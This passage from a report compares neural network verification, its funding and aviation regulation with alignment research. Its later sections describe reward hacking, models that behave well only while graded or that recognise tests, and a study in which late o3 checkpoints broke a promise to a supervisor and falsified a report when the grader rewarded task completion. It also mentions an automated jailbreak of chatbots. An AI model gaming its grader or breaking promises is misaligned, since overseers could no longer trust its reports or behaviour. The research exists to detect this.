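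The programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, defined trust as confidence in a system's ability "to perform an underspecified task". This is an awkward goal for formal methods, which start from a precise specification, but it is probably a more realistic description of what the military wants from autonomous vehicles.

By 2026 the ANSR programme was funding research on language models. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu mentions leading an ANSR-funded team from Collins and the University of Texas at Austin that studied a neuro-symbolic way of fine-tuning these models.

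A small project under another DARPA programme, PROVERS, uses AI in the opposite role. Collins Aerospace (2026) proposes that language models write contracts (formal statements of what each piece of software must do), produce the code and start the verification, so that ordinary product engineers can use tools that currently require a formal methods expert. Nobody needs to prove anything about the language model, because a verifier checks its output. The verifier can reject a bad proof, but it can't check whether the contract describes what the engineer wanted.

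### Philanthropic money

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, paid for some early work that spanned the two communities. In 2015 it awarded about $7 million, mostly donated by Elon Musk, to 37 projects. One grant went to André Platzer, a hybrid systems researcher at Carnegie Mellon, for faster verification of cyber-physical systems that use AI, though most of the projects were not about verification.

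In 2023, NSF opened a much larger joint programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million, a quarter of the $20 million NSF planned to award over two years, and classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, combined the concerns of both communities. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, state their assumptions about its environment, and provide a technique for checking the result. Larger projects, which could receive up to $1.5 million, also had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF accepted either mathematical or empirical guarantees and warned that verifying safety for every possible input might be "difficult, if not impossible".

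NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", a concern from alignment research, among the failures it wanted to prevent. It also invited work on inspecting the internal logic of trained models. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although robustness in general still counted as a form of safety. The exclusion was notable because attacks on image classifiers had drawn many machine learning researchers into verification.

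NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in 2023:

| Institutions | Subject |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting inputs unlike the training data |
| Princeton | Monitoring robots and intervening when necessary |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Power systems during rare events |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Guarantees for reinforcement learning |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with precise constraints |
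| Harvard | Theory of safety for generative AI |
| Illinois, South Carolina | A version of Simplex for learned systems |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Connecting design with adaptation during use |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Safety assessment of autonomous systems |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verifying AI that generates sequences |

Only the Harvard and UCLA projects seem to be mainly about generative AI, so although the funder was worried about advanced AI, the money went largely to work on robots, vehicles and power systems. This is unsurprising because the call's requirements suited people who already worked on those systems.

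One of the Pennsylvania projects shows how much the winners' idea of safety could differ from a proof made in advance. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, one of Verisig's developers, planned to train a four-legged robot, expose it to conditions nobody had predicted, and use what it learned to improve the next design. Matni told Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, that the robot learns more from slipping on a patch of oil than from hours of walking on flat ground, and added, "I'm okay with losing a few robots". This method makes sense for a robot whose falls cost little, but it would be hard to justify for an airliner.

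The call's second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. NSF was later involved in a workshop that produced a report in 2025.

### Europe and Britain

European money was more closely tied to regulation. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, paid for a project on approving machine learning in aviation, and EASA managed it. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)* lists a budget of €1,457,400 for the two years to May 2024. Airbus Protect led the work, and its partners were LNE, the French national testing laboratory, and Numalis, which makes verification software.

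The project studied how to show that training data represent real conditions, that a network will work on new data, and that it will remain reliable under small disturbances. According to EASA, the test cases included ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and the inspection of aircraft from images. EASA was both the regulator and the project's customer, and it used the results in its guidance.

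In Britain, the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation funded the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. In 2021 the programme published AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a learned component. Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly had studied safety cases for neural networks at York nearly twenty years earlier. Bezzecchi and colleagues list AMLAS among the documents that influenced the draft aviation standard. The government research agency ARIA has since funded Safeguarded AI, which tries to extend formal guarantees to advanced AI.

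### What the regulators ask for

EASA chose to write general guidance before approving its first applications, while the FAA preferred to start with individual applications and generalise later.

EASA's main idea is learning assurance. Engineers must show that they found and corrected errors in the data, the training and the finished network, instead of tracing weights to requirements. Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. It worked out the steps in two projects with Daedalean, an AI avionics company. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* reports that the second ended in May 2021.

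EASA also asks developers for a measurable limit on how much worse a network may do on new data than on its training data. Developers can support this limit with tests, statistics or mathematical analysis, so a proof is optional.

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied how useful proofs could be for a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance crews on the ground use the estimates, so this was a fairly safe network to start with. The two organizations reported in April 2023 that formal methods could check its stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended. They concluded that the tools would have to handle larger networks and more inputs.

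Collins turned this kind of problem into a competition benchmark, which α,β-CROWN solved completely in 2026. This result is good evidence of progress on the original application, but much weaker evidence about a network that processes camera images.

Collins has also tried to replace statistical limits with proofs. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes dividing a network's whole input space into regions and using a verifier to prove that the error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, engineers collect or generate more data and divide the region further. Clavière's team used this method to verify an avionics network. It only suits networks with few inputs, each with a known range.

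Even in such cases, it can be hard to decide which inputs to include. Engineers often take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and verify the network over the box these ranges form. Suppose a network's inputs are altitude and air pressure. Normal pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals at sea level and 194 at 12,000 metres. The box also contains 1,013 hectopascals at 12,000 metres, and a counterexample there would be irrelevant to real flights.

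Cong Liu instead proposes using the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. This excludes the impossible point above. The hull still allows some unrealistic points, because pressure falls along a curve and the hull includes the straight line between the curve's ends. At 6,000 metres, that line gives about 604 hectopascals, but the normal value is 472. Current verifiers can use the hull directly, which makes it a practical compromise.

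The FAA wants evidence about the finished network more than about how developers made it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency has described six characteristics developers should measure, including the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. This sensitivity to input changes is close to local robustness, and a verifier could bound it. The FAA's main example so far is the Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes. Collins and the FAA took more than a year to agree on an approach, according to Evans (2025) in *Certifying the Future*, and Collins submitted test results as its verification evidence.

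Both regulators also support research into other kinds of evidence. The FAA sponsored work at GE by Paul, Prince and colleagues, who apply a set of "overarching properties" to an AI system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. The properties are that the specification captures what people want, that the system meets the specification, and that anything else the system does is harmless. A network verifier can't check the first property.

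### Standards still in draft

Both regulators accept DO-178C for ordinary software and would like a similar common standard for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to develop one. Its draft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, went out for public consultation in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then expected to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in 2027.

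The first version will cover only levels C and D, where failures are less serious. The committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. The FAA also worries that the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the resulting network.

The delay matters to EASA, which wants to use the standard in its own rules. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA's June 2026 concept paper extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no person present. These are much harder to verify than the fixed advisory networks both regulators started with.

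Outside aviation, the car industry has ISO/PAS 8800, a recent document on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Fink, Adiego and colleagues note in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that it recommends formal methods for high-risk systems, as do two more general ISO/IEC documents. But IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, doesn't consider neural networks, so it gives no guidance on them to places like CERN, the particle physics laboratory, which has studied networks for cooling towers and other equipment. CERN's engineers have verified some properties of a cooling tower controller, including which fan speeds it can reach.

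### Has a certified product relied on a proof?

There is no public record of a certified product whose approval depended on neural network verification. The Collins altitude network comes closest to an approved use of a neural network, but the agreement with the FAA was based on documentation and tests. The network's level D rating means a failure would have only minor effects.

More safety-critical products were still unapproved in late 2025. Daedalean was seeking level C approval for PilotEye, which uses a camera to spot other aircraft. By June 2025, regulators had completed two of four audits, and AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that the company expected certification by the end of the year. In October, AOPA wrote that nobody had certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. Ryan's account of EASA's work in September 2026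 mentions no completed approvals either.

The way regulators have introduced AI probably explains part of this. At levels C and D, they may accept testing and good records, so a company has little reason to pay for a proof. A proof would be worth much more at level A, where a failure could kill everyone aboard. But EASA will not initially accept neural networks at level A or B, partly because it considers the methods for assuring them too immature.

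## Where did the researchers meet, and do they read alignment research?

Researchers who verify neural networks came from logic, program analysis, control theory and machine learning, which each have their own conferences. In 2018 they began to organise meetings specifically about learned systems. The programmes show which groups were talking to each other, but people who attended meetings with alignment researchers did not necessarily read their papers. Studies of citations and co-authors are better evidence of whether they did.

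### Thessaloniki, Oxford and Stanford

The first Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS) took place in Thessaloniki in April 2018. Its *Call for Papers* starts with self-driving cars, which by then relied heavily on deep learning. The organisers asked how formal methods could help people explain and predict what a learned component does, and decide who is to blame after an accident. The programme committee included Rüdiger Ehlers and Xiaowei Huang, who had worked on two of the first verifiers, Planet and DLV.

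In July the Federated Logic Conference (FLoC), a joint meeting of several logic conferences, hosted a one-day summit in Oxford called Machine Learning Meets Formal Methods. FLoC promised leaders from NVIDIA, Google, DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics. One speaker was Christian Szegedy, who led the 2013 paper on adversarial examples.

Alignment and verification shared a morning's programme at FLoC. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, spoke on "provably beneficial" AI. He expected machines to surpass people at many real-world decisions, and argued that researchers should stop building systems that optimise whatever objective someone gives them and build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. Later that morning came a talk on AI2, the ETH Zurich verifier, titled "AI Safety and Robustness with Abstract Interpretation". The two speakers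 used the vocabulary of safety and proof for quite different problems. AI2 needs a written specification, while Russell was worried about what happens when the written objective is wrong.

An afternoon talk on joint work with Nathan Fulton described a method similar to shielding, in which a monitor checks whether observations still fit the model used in the proof. If they don't, the learner stops pursuing efficiency and tries to return to conditions the model covers.

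The next large meeting was in March 2019, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a three-day symposium at Stanford on verifying neural networks. The organisers included Clark Barrett and Guy Katz, who worked on Reluplex, Luca Pulina, who worked on the 2010 proof tool, and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich. They complained that results were appearing separately in formal verification, security, systems and AI, and AAAI lists connecting those fields among the symposium's aims.

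They largely succeeded in bringing the tool builders together. The AAAI programme included talks on Marabou, Verisig and Sherlock, a talk by Huan Zhang, who worked on CROWN, and an invited talk by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham on making verification tighter and more scalable. The last session was a discussion of benchmark formats, and the yearly verification competition began the following year. None of the 18 contributed talks mentions alignment in its title.

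### Control theory and machine learning

Control engineers started a separate conference, Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC), two months later at MIT. It brought them together with machine learning and robotics researchers. Co-organiser Ben Recht explained in MIT News' *IDSS hosts inaugural Learning for Dynamics and Control conference* that "they all converged on a very similar set of research problems". The National Science Foundation and the research offices of the US Air Force, Navy and Army sponsored the conference.

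According to L4DC, its founders wanted "a new community of people that think rigorously across the disciplines". But they gave priority to physical processes that a computer controls in real time, which leaves out most of what alignment researchers study. The conference has met every year since, and L4DC's *8th Annual Learning for Dynamics & Control Conference*, held in 2026, invited papers on much the same topics as the first.

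A few people connect this conference with the verification meetings. George Pappas helped organise the first L4DC and co-authored the Verisig talk at Stanford. PMLR's *Volume 331* lists Lars Lindemann as an editor of the 2026 L4DC proceedings, and he was an invited speaker at that summer's Symposium on AI Verification.

Verification researchers also met at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest machine learning conferences. According to the ICML schedule, speakers at its first workshop on the subject, in 2022, included Suman Jana on branch and bound and M. Pawan Kumar on using neural networks to verify neural networks. The *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, in 2023, had eight invited speakers and was intended to make machine learning researchers more aware of the field.

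How well this worked is a matter of opinion. Urban, in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning*, says that much of the formal methods community's verification research has involved "minimal dialogue and collaboration" with machine learning researchers, who often undervalue it. This is one researcher's account, and it fits some parts of the field better than others. α,β-CROWN, for example, is a verifier developed mostly by machine learning researchers. But organisers evidently still see a gap. Ruchkin (2025), in *Call for Papers*, announced another event to "unite diverse communities", this one on testing and verifying robots and vehicles. At the same conference, in January 2026, VNN-COMP ran a half-day session to teach newcomers how to propose benchmarks and enter tools.

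### Why the ninth symposium is also the third

The Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) met in Lisbon in July 2026. SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026) and Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026), for that year's verification competition, call it the ninth SAIV. But the competition's report, by Ladner and colleagues, calls it the third.

Both numbers are right because they start from different years. In 2024 FoMLAS merged with a smaller workshop, WOLVERINE, and took a new name. Guy Katz's *Call for Papers* (2024) described the merged event as a continuation of both workshops and numbered it the seventh, following the sixth FoMLAS in Paris. The publisher began a new series of proceedings that year and starts its numbering from 2024.

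| Year | Meeting | Number in the call | Number in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | FoMLAS, Thessaloniki | 1st | – |
| 2023 | FoMLAS, Paris | 6th | – |
| 2024 | SAIV, Montreal | 7th | 1st |
| 2025 | SAIV, Zagreb | 8th | 2nd |
| 2026 | SAIV, Lisbon | 9th | 3rd |

One book uses both numbering systems. *Preface* (Giacobbe and Lukina, 2026) introduces it as the proceedings of the eighth symposium, but the book's title includes "Second".

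The symposium is still small. WOLVERINE's *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks* reports about 30 people in each session in 2023. In 2025 SAIV received 28 submissions and accepted 13, four of them extended abstracts. In 2026 it received 34, from which the editors of *AI Verification* chose 17 full papers and four contributions about the competition. The field is larger than these numbers suggest, since many researchers send their best work to larger conferences and some come to SAIV only to present that work again.

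One of the eleven topics in the 2026 call mentions AI safety ("neuro-symbolic reasoning for AI safety"), and none mentions alignment or language models. But there was some direct contact in 2025, when the organisers invited Nora Ammann of ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, to give one of six talks, each followed by a round-table discussion.

### Citations and co-authors

Anyone measuring contact between the fields first has to decide what counts as AI safety. The safety engineers who founded the WAISE workshop in 2018 used the term for matters such as standards and liability for accidents with autonomous cars. Many alignment researchers use it mainly for the risks of very capable AI. Whether a study finds that verification is part of AI safety can therefore depend on which papers it collects.

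In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science built by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The map groups papers into clusters by how they cite one another. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a keyword from their list, such as "adversarial example" or "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it). They found 42 and, after reading titles and abstracts, kept eight, which contained 15,197 papers in total. They described a ninth separately because it was mostly non-technical.

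| Main subject of the cluster | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 4,406 |
| Adversarial examples, poisoned data and backdoors | 967 |
| Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 |
| Interpretability of machine learning models | 3,521 |
| Extracting rules from neural networks | 1,483 |
| Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 |
| Learning goals from human behaviour and feedback | 1,352 |
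| People teaching robots | 435 |
| AI risk and the future of AI (described separately) | 1,268 |

Testing and verification have their own cluster. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into technical research problems, is in the last cluster, with books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Because the clusters are based on citations, this is fairly good evidence that the two literatures were separate when CSET drew the map, before August 2021.

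Papers in different clusters can still cite one another, so the clustering doesn't show that the two groups ignored each other. Toner and Acharya don't report how many citations run between these two clusters. Their keywords include several alignment terms but nothing about verification, so a cluster of verification papers could enter the list only if enough of its papers matched the other keywords. A cluster made up mostly of control theory papers would probably have failed the requirement that half its papers be about AI.

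In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) defined the field much more broadly. In November 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*, and kept 383 after reading them.

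About 10% of the 383 papers present algorithms with mathematical proofs, some of which use Lyapunov functions. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety grew naturally out of older work in safety engineering.

The conclusion depends partly on what Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for and what they excluded. A search for "robust" will find many papers on classifiers that tolerate noise, whether or not their authors consider themselves AI safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dropped papers that were useful only for one narrow application, which may have removed some work on aircraft and vehicles. They also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and most work that had not been peer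 reviewed, so much of alignment research is missing. They mapped which terms appear together in abstracts, but two groups can use the same terms without reading each other's work.

Co-authorship is a stricter test, since people who write a paper together have certainly been in contact. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics, but this division is different from the one between alignment and formal methods. The sample leaves out specialist verification and control conferences such as CAV and CDC. The network analysis also drops authors with only one paper in the sample, which leaves 4,564 people, about 22% of the total. Someone with ten papers at CAV and one at a machine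 learning conference would not appear in the network.

A smaller study, *What holds AI safety together?*, maps the co-authors of 200 hand-picked papers. Its compilers started with landmark papers and added others from X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Google Scholar pages of prominent researchers, to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. They found many ties between different kinds of institution, although Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated less with outsiders than universities and nonprofits did. One reader objected that a few organisations' own lists would have supplied 400 to 500 papers, many of them not among the 200. The bigger problem for the present question is that the sample could include a verification paper only if alignment researchers already considered it part of their field.

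There is also a little evidence about influence in the other direction. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares alignment papers with the standards of safety engineering. In a pilot, one person checked ten papers for five practices. None of the papers on interpretability or on training with human feedback evaluated the worst case, which is what a verifier does. The paper argues that one practice "cannot be common" because the upper limit of its estimated frequency is 27.8%. That seems too strong a claim to base on ten papers and one reader, and a practice found in a quarter of all papers would be fairly common anyway. A larger study of at least 30 papers is planned.

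None of these studies counts how often verification papers cite alignment papers, or the reverse. A first count would not be hard, because the SAIV proceedings for 2025 and 2026 together contain fewer than 40 papers. For now, the CSET clusters are the closest evidence, but they predate the chatbots that brought language models to most researchers' attention.

### People who worked on both sides

Some researchers certainly know both literatures, because they contributed to both. Such people are easy to find if one looks for them, so their existence shows that researchers can move between the fields, but not how often they do.

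Jacob Steinhardt is the clearest case. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and, two years later, the paper on the certified defence that trains a network together with its guarantee. In 2021 he wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman. Hendrycks later explained that they wrote it for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. This is a problem for anyone counting keywords or citations, because a paper may come out of a concern with advanced AI and avoid saying so, and its readers may take up the technical problem without learning why the authors chose it.

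Zico Kolter, who developed a certified defence with Eric Wong, has moved between more of these groups than almost anyone. He spoke at the first L4DC in 2019 and opened the second ICML workshop on verification with *Opening Remarks* (2023). That same year he helped develop an automated attack that gets chatbots to ignore their safety training, which extended the study of adversarial examples to language models. OpenAI appointed him to its board in 2024, and he became chair of its safety and security committee.

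Anca Dragan came from robotics. With Stuart Russell and others, Dragan wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which a robot has to work out what a person wants while helping them. The paper develops the idea Russell presented to the logicians in Oxford, and it is one of the 11 papers from which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started following references. At the first L4DC, Dragan spoke about how robots can model the people they interact with. For researchers like these, alignment and control were never entirely separate, because a robot that shares a road or a kitchen with people has to infer their goals and avoid hitting them.

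Changliu Liu and Jaime Fisac moved from controlling machines towards work on language models. Liu gave the first contributed talk at the 2019 Stanford symposium, presenting a survey of verification algorithms written with Barrett, Kochenderfer and others, and later helped to organise the verification competition. In 2025 Liu and Fisac both worked on ReGuard, a safety filter for language models. They brought control theory's methods to this work, so it is better evidence that control engineers now study the same systems as alignment researchers than that they have adopted alignment methods.

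A researcher's employer is a poor guide to what they study. By 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham was at Google Research, and Rudy Bunel and M. Pawan Kumar, who had worked together on branch and bound, were at DeepMind. Their company was building some of the most advanced AI systems in the world, but the paper the three presented together that year in an ICML poster session was about guarantees for neural networks that solve equations from physics.

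## How does this work differ from machine learning alignment research?

Engineers who verify neural networks and alignment researchers both worry that AI systems will do something other than what people want. They disagree most about how much of what people want can be written as a precise specification. Three statements from 2015 and 2016 already showed this difference, and they still describe the two traditions well.

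### Three agendas

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides the technical problem into four parts. Verification means checking that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets them doesn't still behave in unwanted ways. Security means preventing intruders from manipulating the system, and control means ensuring that people can still correct it once it is running. The article first appeared in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities.

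Formal methods have a prominent place in it. Russell and his co-authors cite DARPA's HACMS programme and Pulina and Tacchella's proof tool, and they give the general form of a proof about an AI system:

if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ

Even if such a proof is correct, the system can still do harm, because the assumption φ may be false in the real world or the requirement ψ may not be what anyone wanted. No further proof can rule out a bad ψ, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

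*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed machine learning systems. It describes five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends only on the mess, it may knock over a vase to finish sooner, or find a way to earn the reward without cleaning. Even with the right objective, it can't ask someone about every object before throwing it away. It may also do damage while learning, for example by trying a wet mop on an electrical socket, or bring habits that suit an office to a factory floor.

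Amodei and colleagues found plenty of earlier research on the dangers of learning and much less on wrong objectives. They also borrowed from control theory. To prevent side effects, they suggested, among other ideas, starting from behaviour known to be safe and improving on it cautiously, which they compared to reachability analysis.

A month later, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, approached the subject from formal methods. They began with what a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. Most of their five challenges come from the difficulty of supplying these for a learned system:

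- In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone model how other drivers behave.
- Nobody has a formal specification for recognising a person.
- A learned system is hard to simplify for analysis, and it may change as it sees new data.
- Existing tools mostly answer yes-or-no questions, while safety may depend on probabilities, and engineers also need tools that generate realistic test cases.
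- Engineers don't know how to design such a system so that it is correct from the start.

When a learned component can't be formally specified, Seshia and his co-authors propose specifying the behavior of the whole system instead. An engineer who can't define "pedestrian" can still require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object. They believe that most systems allow something similar, and they published a later version of the argument in 2022. The approach works well for cars because distance is measurable. It helps much less with a chatbot, where a requirement for the whole system, such as giving good advice, is as hard to define as anything inside it.

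### A gamed reward and a wrong specification

Russell and colleagues illustrate a bad requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

Suppose a floor has 10 grams of dirt. A robot that cleans it once collects 10 grams, while one that then dumps the dirt and cleans it up again, twice, collects 30. If the specification requires at least 30 grams, a verifier can prove that the dumping robot is correct. If the reward is one point per gram, training will favour the dumping robot because it scores three times as much. Formal methods researchers would call this mistake a specification error, and alignment researchers would call it reward hacking.

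The obvious correction is to measure how clean the floor is instead, which works for a verifier because it has a model of the floor. A robot in training has only its sensors, so the second specification has the same kind of gap as the first. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

The two communities tend to discover specification errors in different ways. Engineers usually verify a finished network that was not trained to exploit the specification, so an error can show up as a false alarm, as happened with ACAS Xu, where one badly chosen property produced 35 harmless counterexamples. In alignment research, the network is trained on the written objective itself. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the network is likely to learn to exploit an error that raises its score, and the result looks like success. Alignment researchers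 therefore have good reason to be more suspicious of written objectives than control engineers are.

Not every alignment failure is a specification error, however. In one well-known experiment, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. The reward was correct, but the agent behaved correctly only until someone moved the coin. In the terms of Russell and colleagues, the assumption about the environment, φ, had become false.

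### A turn rule and a question about motives

One ACAS Xu specification covers an intruder that is nearby and approaching from the left. The network must advise a strong right turn, so that advisory must have the lowest score:

s_strong right < min(s_clear, s_weak left, s_weak right, s_strong left)

This is one of the properties that Reluplex proved.

A typical alignment question is whether a language model is trying to help people or to get high scores from its grader, usually another program that rates its answers during reinforcement learning. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards helpful answers.

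| | The turn rule | The reward question |
|---|---|---|
| System studied | A fixed network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs | A language model with billions of parameters, often still in training |
| Source of the specification | A rule about distances, angles and speeds | An intention that nobody has defined formally |
| What people fear | A wrong advisory in some state that nobody tested | Good behaviour that lasts only while someone is grading it |
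| Evidence | A proof for every state in a region | Experiments, searches of records and measurements inside the model |
| After a failure | Correct the rule or the network, then try the proof again | Retrain, monitor or restrict the model, then look for new ways to test it |

A language model is vastly larger than the ACAS Xu network. It can also often work out from the text it is given that it is probably being tested, and this difference matters at least as much as size. The ACAS Xu network has no information about whether anyone is verifying it, so a check cannot change its behaviour.

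Alignment researchers also tend to worry more about future systems than present ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. Aircraft engineers usually worry about the network that is going into the aircraft. Because that network already exists, they can run a verifier on it and prove something about it, which nobody can do for a future model.

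### Why a chatbot's safety is harder to define

In February 2025, a workshop in Philadelphia brought together the researchers funded by NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, most of whom came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. The organiser, Rajeev Alur, also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language. According to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), safety in chatbots and medical advice is as important as safety in robots, but "less well-defined".

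Participants used "safety" in three senses. It can mean that a system avoids certain states, as when a quadrotor must not hit the ceiling, or that it resists attackers. It can also concern users, who may need to know what the system will do and where its limits are. Verification tools deal mostly with the first two senses, which leave out the circumstances that determine how much harm an action does. For example, a robot spilling water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could be dangerous in the home of someone who needs care.

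The participants wanted specification languages that could express such circumstances, as well as vaguer properties such as whether people feel safe, but they didn't say how to do this. They also acknowledged that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, and that strong bounds on the behaviour of large language models are hard to obtain in practice.

One proposal at the workshop, to count a model as unsafe if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons, comes very close to alignment research. A network verifier checks a model's outputs but not the reasons behind them, and wrong reasons may do no harm until an input falls outside the range the verifier checked.

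The reward question can take the same form. A model that seeks reward may well satisfy the statement "if a grader will score this answer, the answer is helpful". Ordinary tests support that statement because they score the answers, but users need answers to be helpful whether or not a grader will score them.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish reward-seeking models from other models. If a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, changing that belief should change the behaviour.

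The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what the grader rewards. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test. In one attempt that did state it in the prompt, a model chose what the users wanted on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

Their early attempts changed the belief about only one party, and the results were hard to interpret. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a helpful model might follow the grader's preferences because it assumes that users share them.

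Højmark and colleagues therefore put the parties in conflict. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants an action and the developers want the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two:

(rate of the action when only the grader wants it) − (rate when only the developers want it)

They first tried this on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training, which was the least successful of the three. This is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the method has still not passed every test with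 a known answer.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. On coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader. When the conflict was between users, leadership and European law, with no grader involved, the differences changed much less, so later versions were probably not just better at absorbing documents.

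The more worrying experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then got a task it could complete only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

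The belief about the grader multiplied the odds that the late version would break its promise by nearly 70, and the odds for the early version by about two. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, and it became honest only after reading that honesty would be rewarded. A company whose graders do reward honesty might therefore see a model that keeps its promises, but learn little about what the model would do without those graders.

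A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern. The results aren't direct evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Even on coding style, the increase was weaker and less certain in two of the four main sets of tasks, and they don't know why.

This method resembles verifying a property of two copies of a network, which VNN-LIB 2.0 can express. "The model acts the same way whatever it believes about the grader" is such a property. But no input range corresponds to a belief, and Højmark and colleagues had to alter the model's weights to create a belief. They could compare samples of behaviour, but they had nothing a verifier could check.

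### From one experiment to a company's models

A developer has to judge many possible failures together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. Its eight main claims resemble a safety case, but the steps are matters of judgement. One claim is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four other claims support this one, covering experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and the results of alignment tests. Two of the four conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

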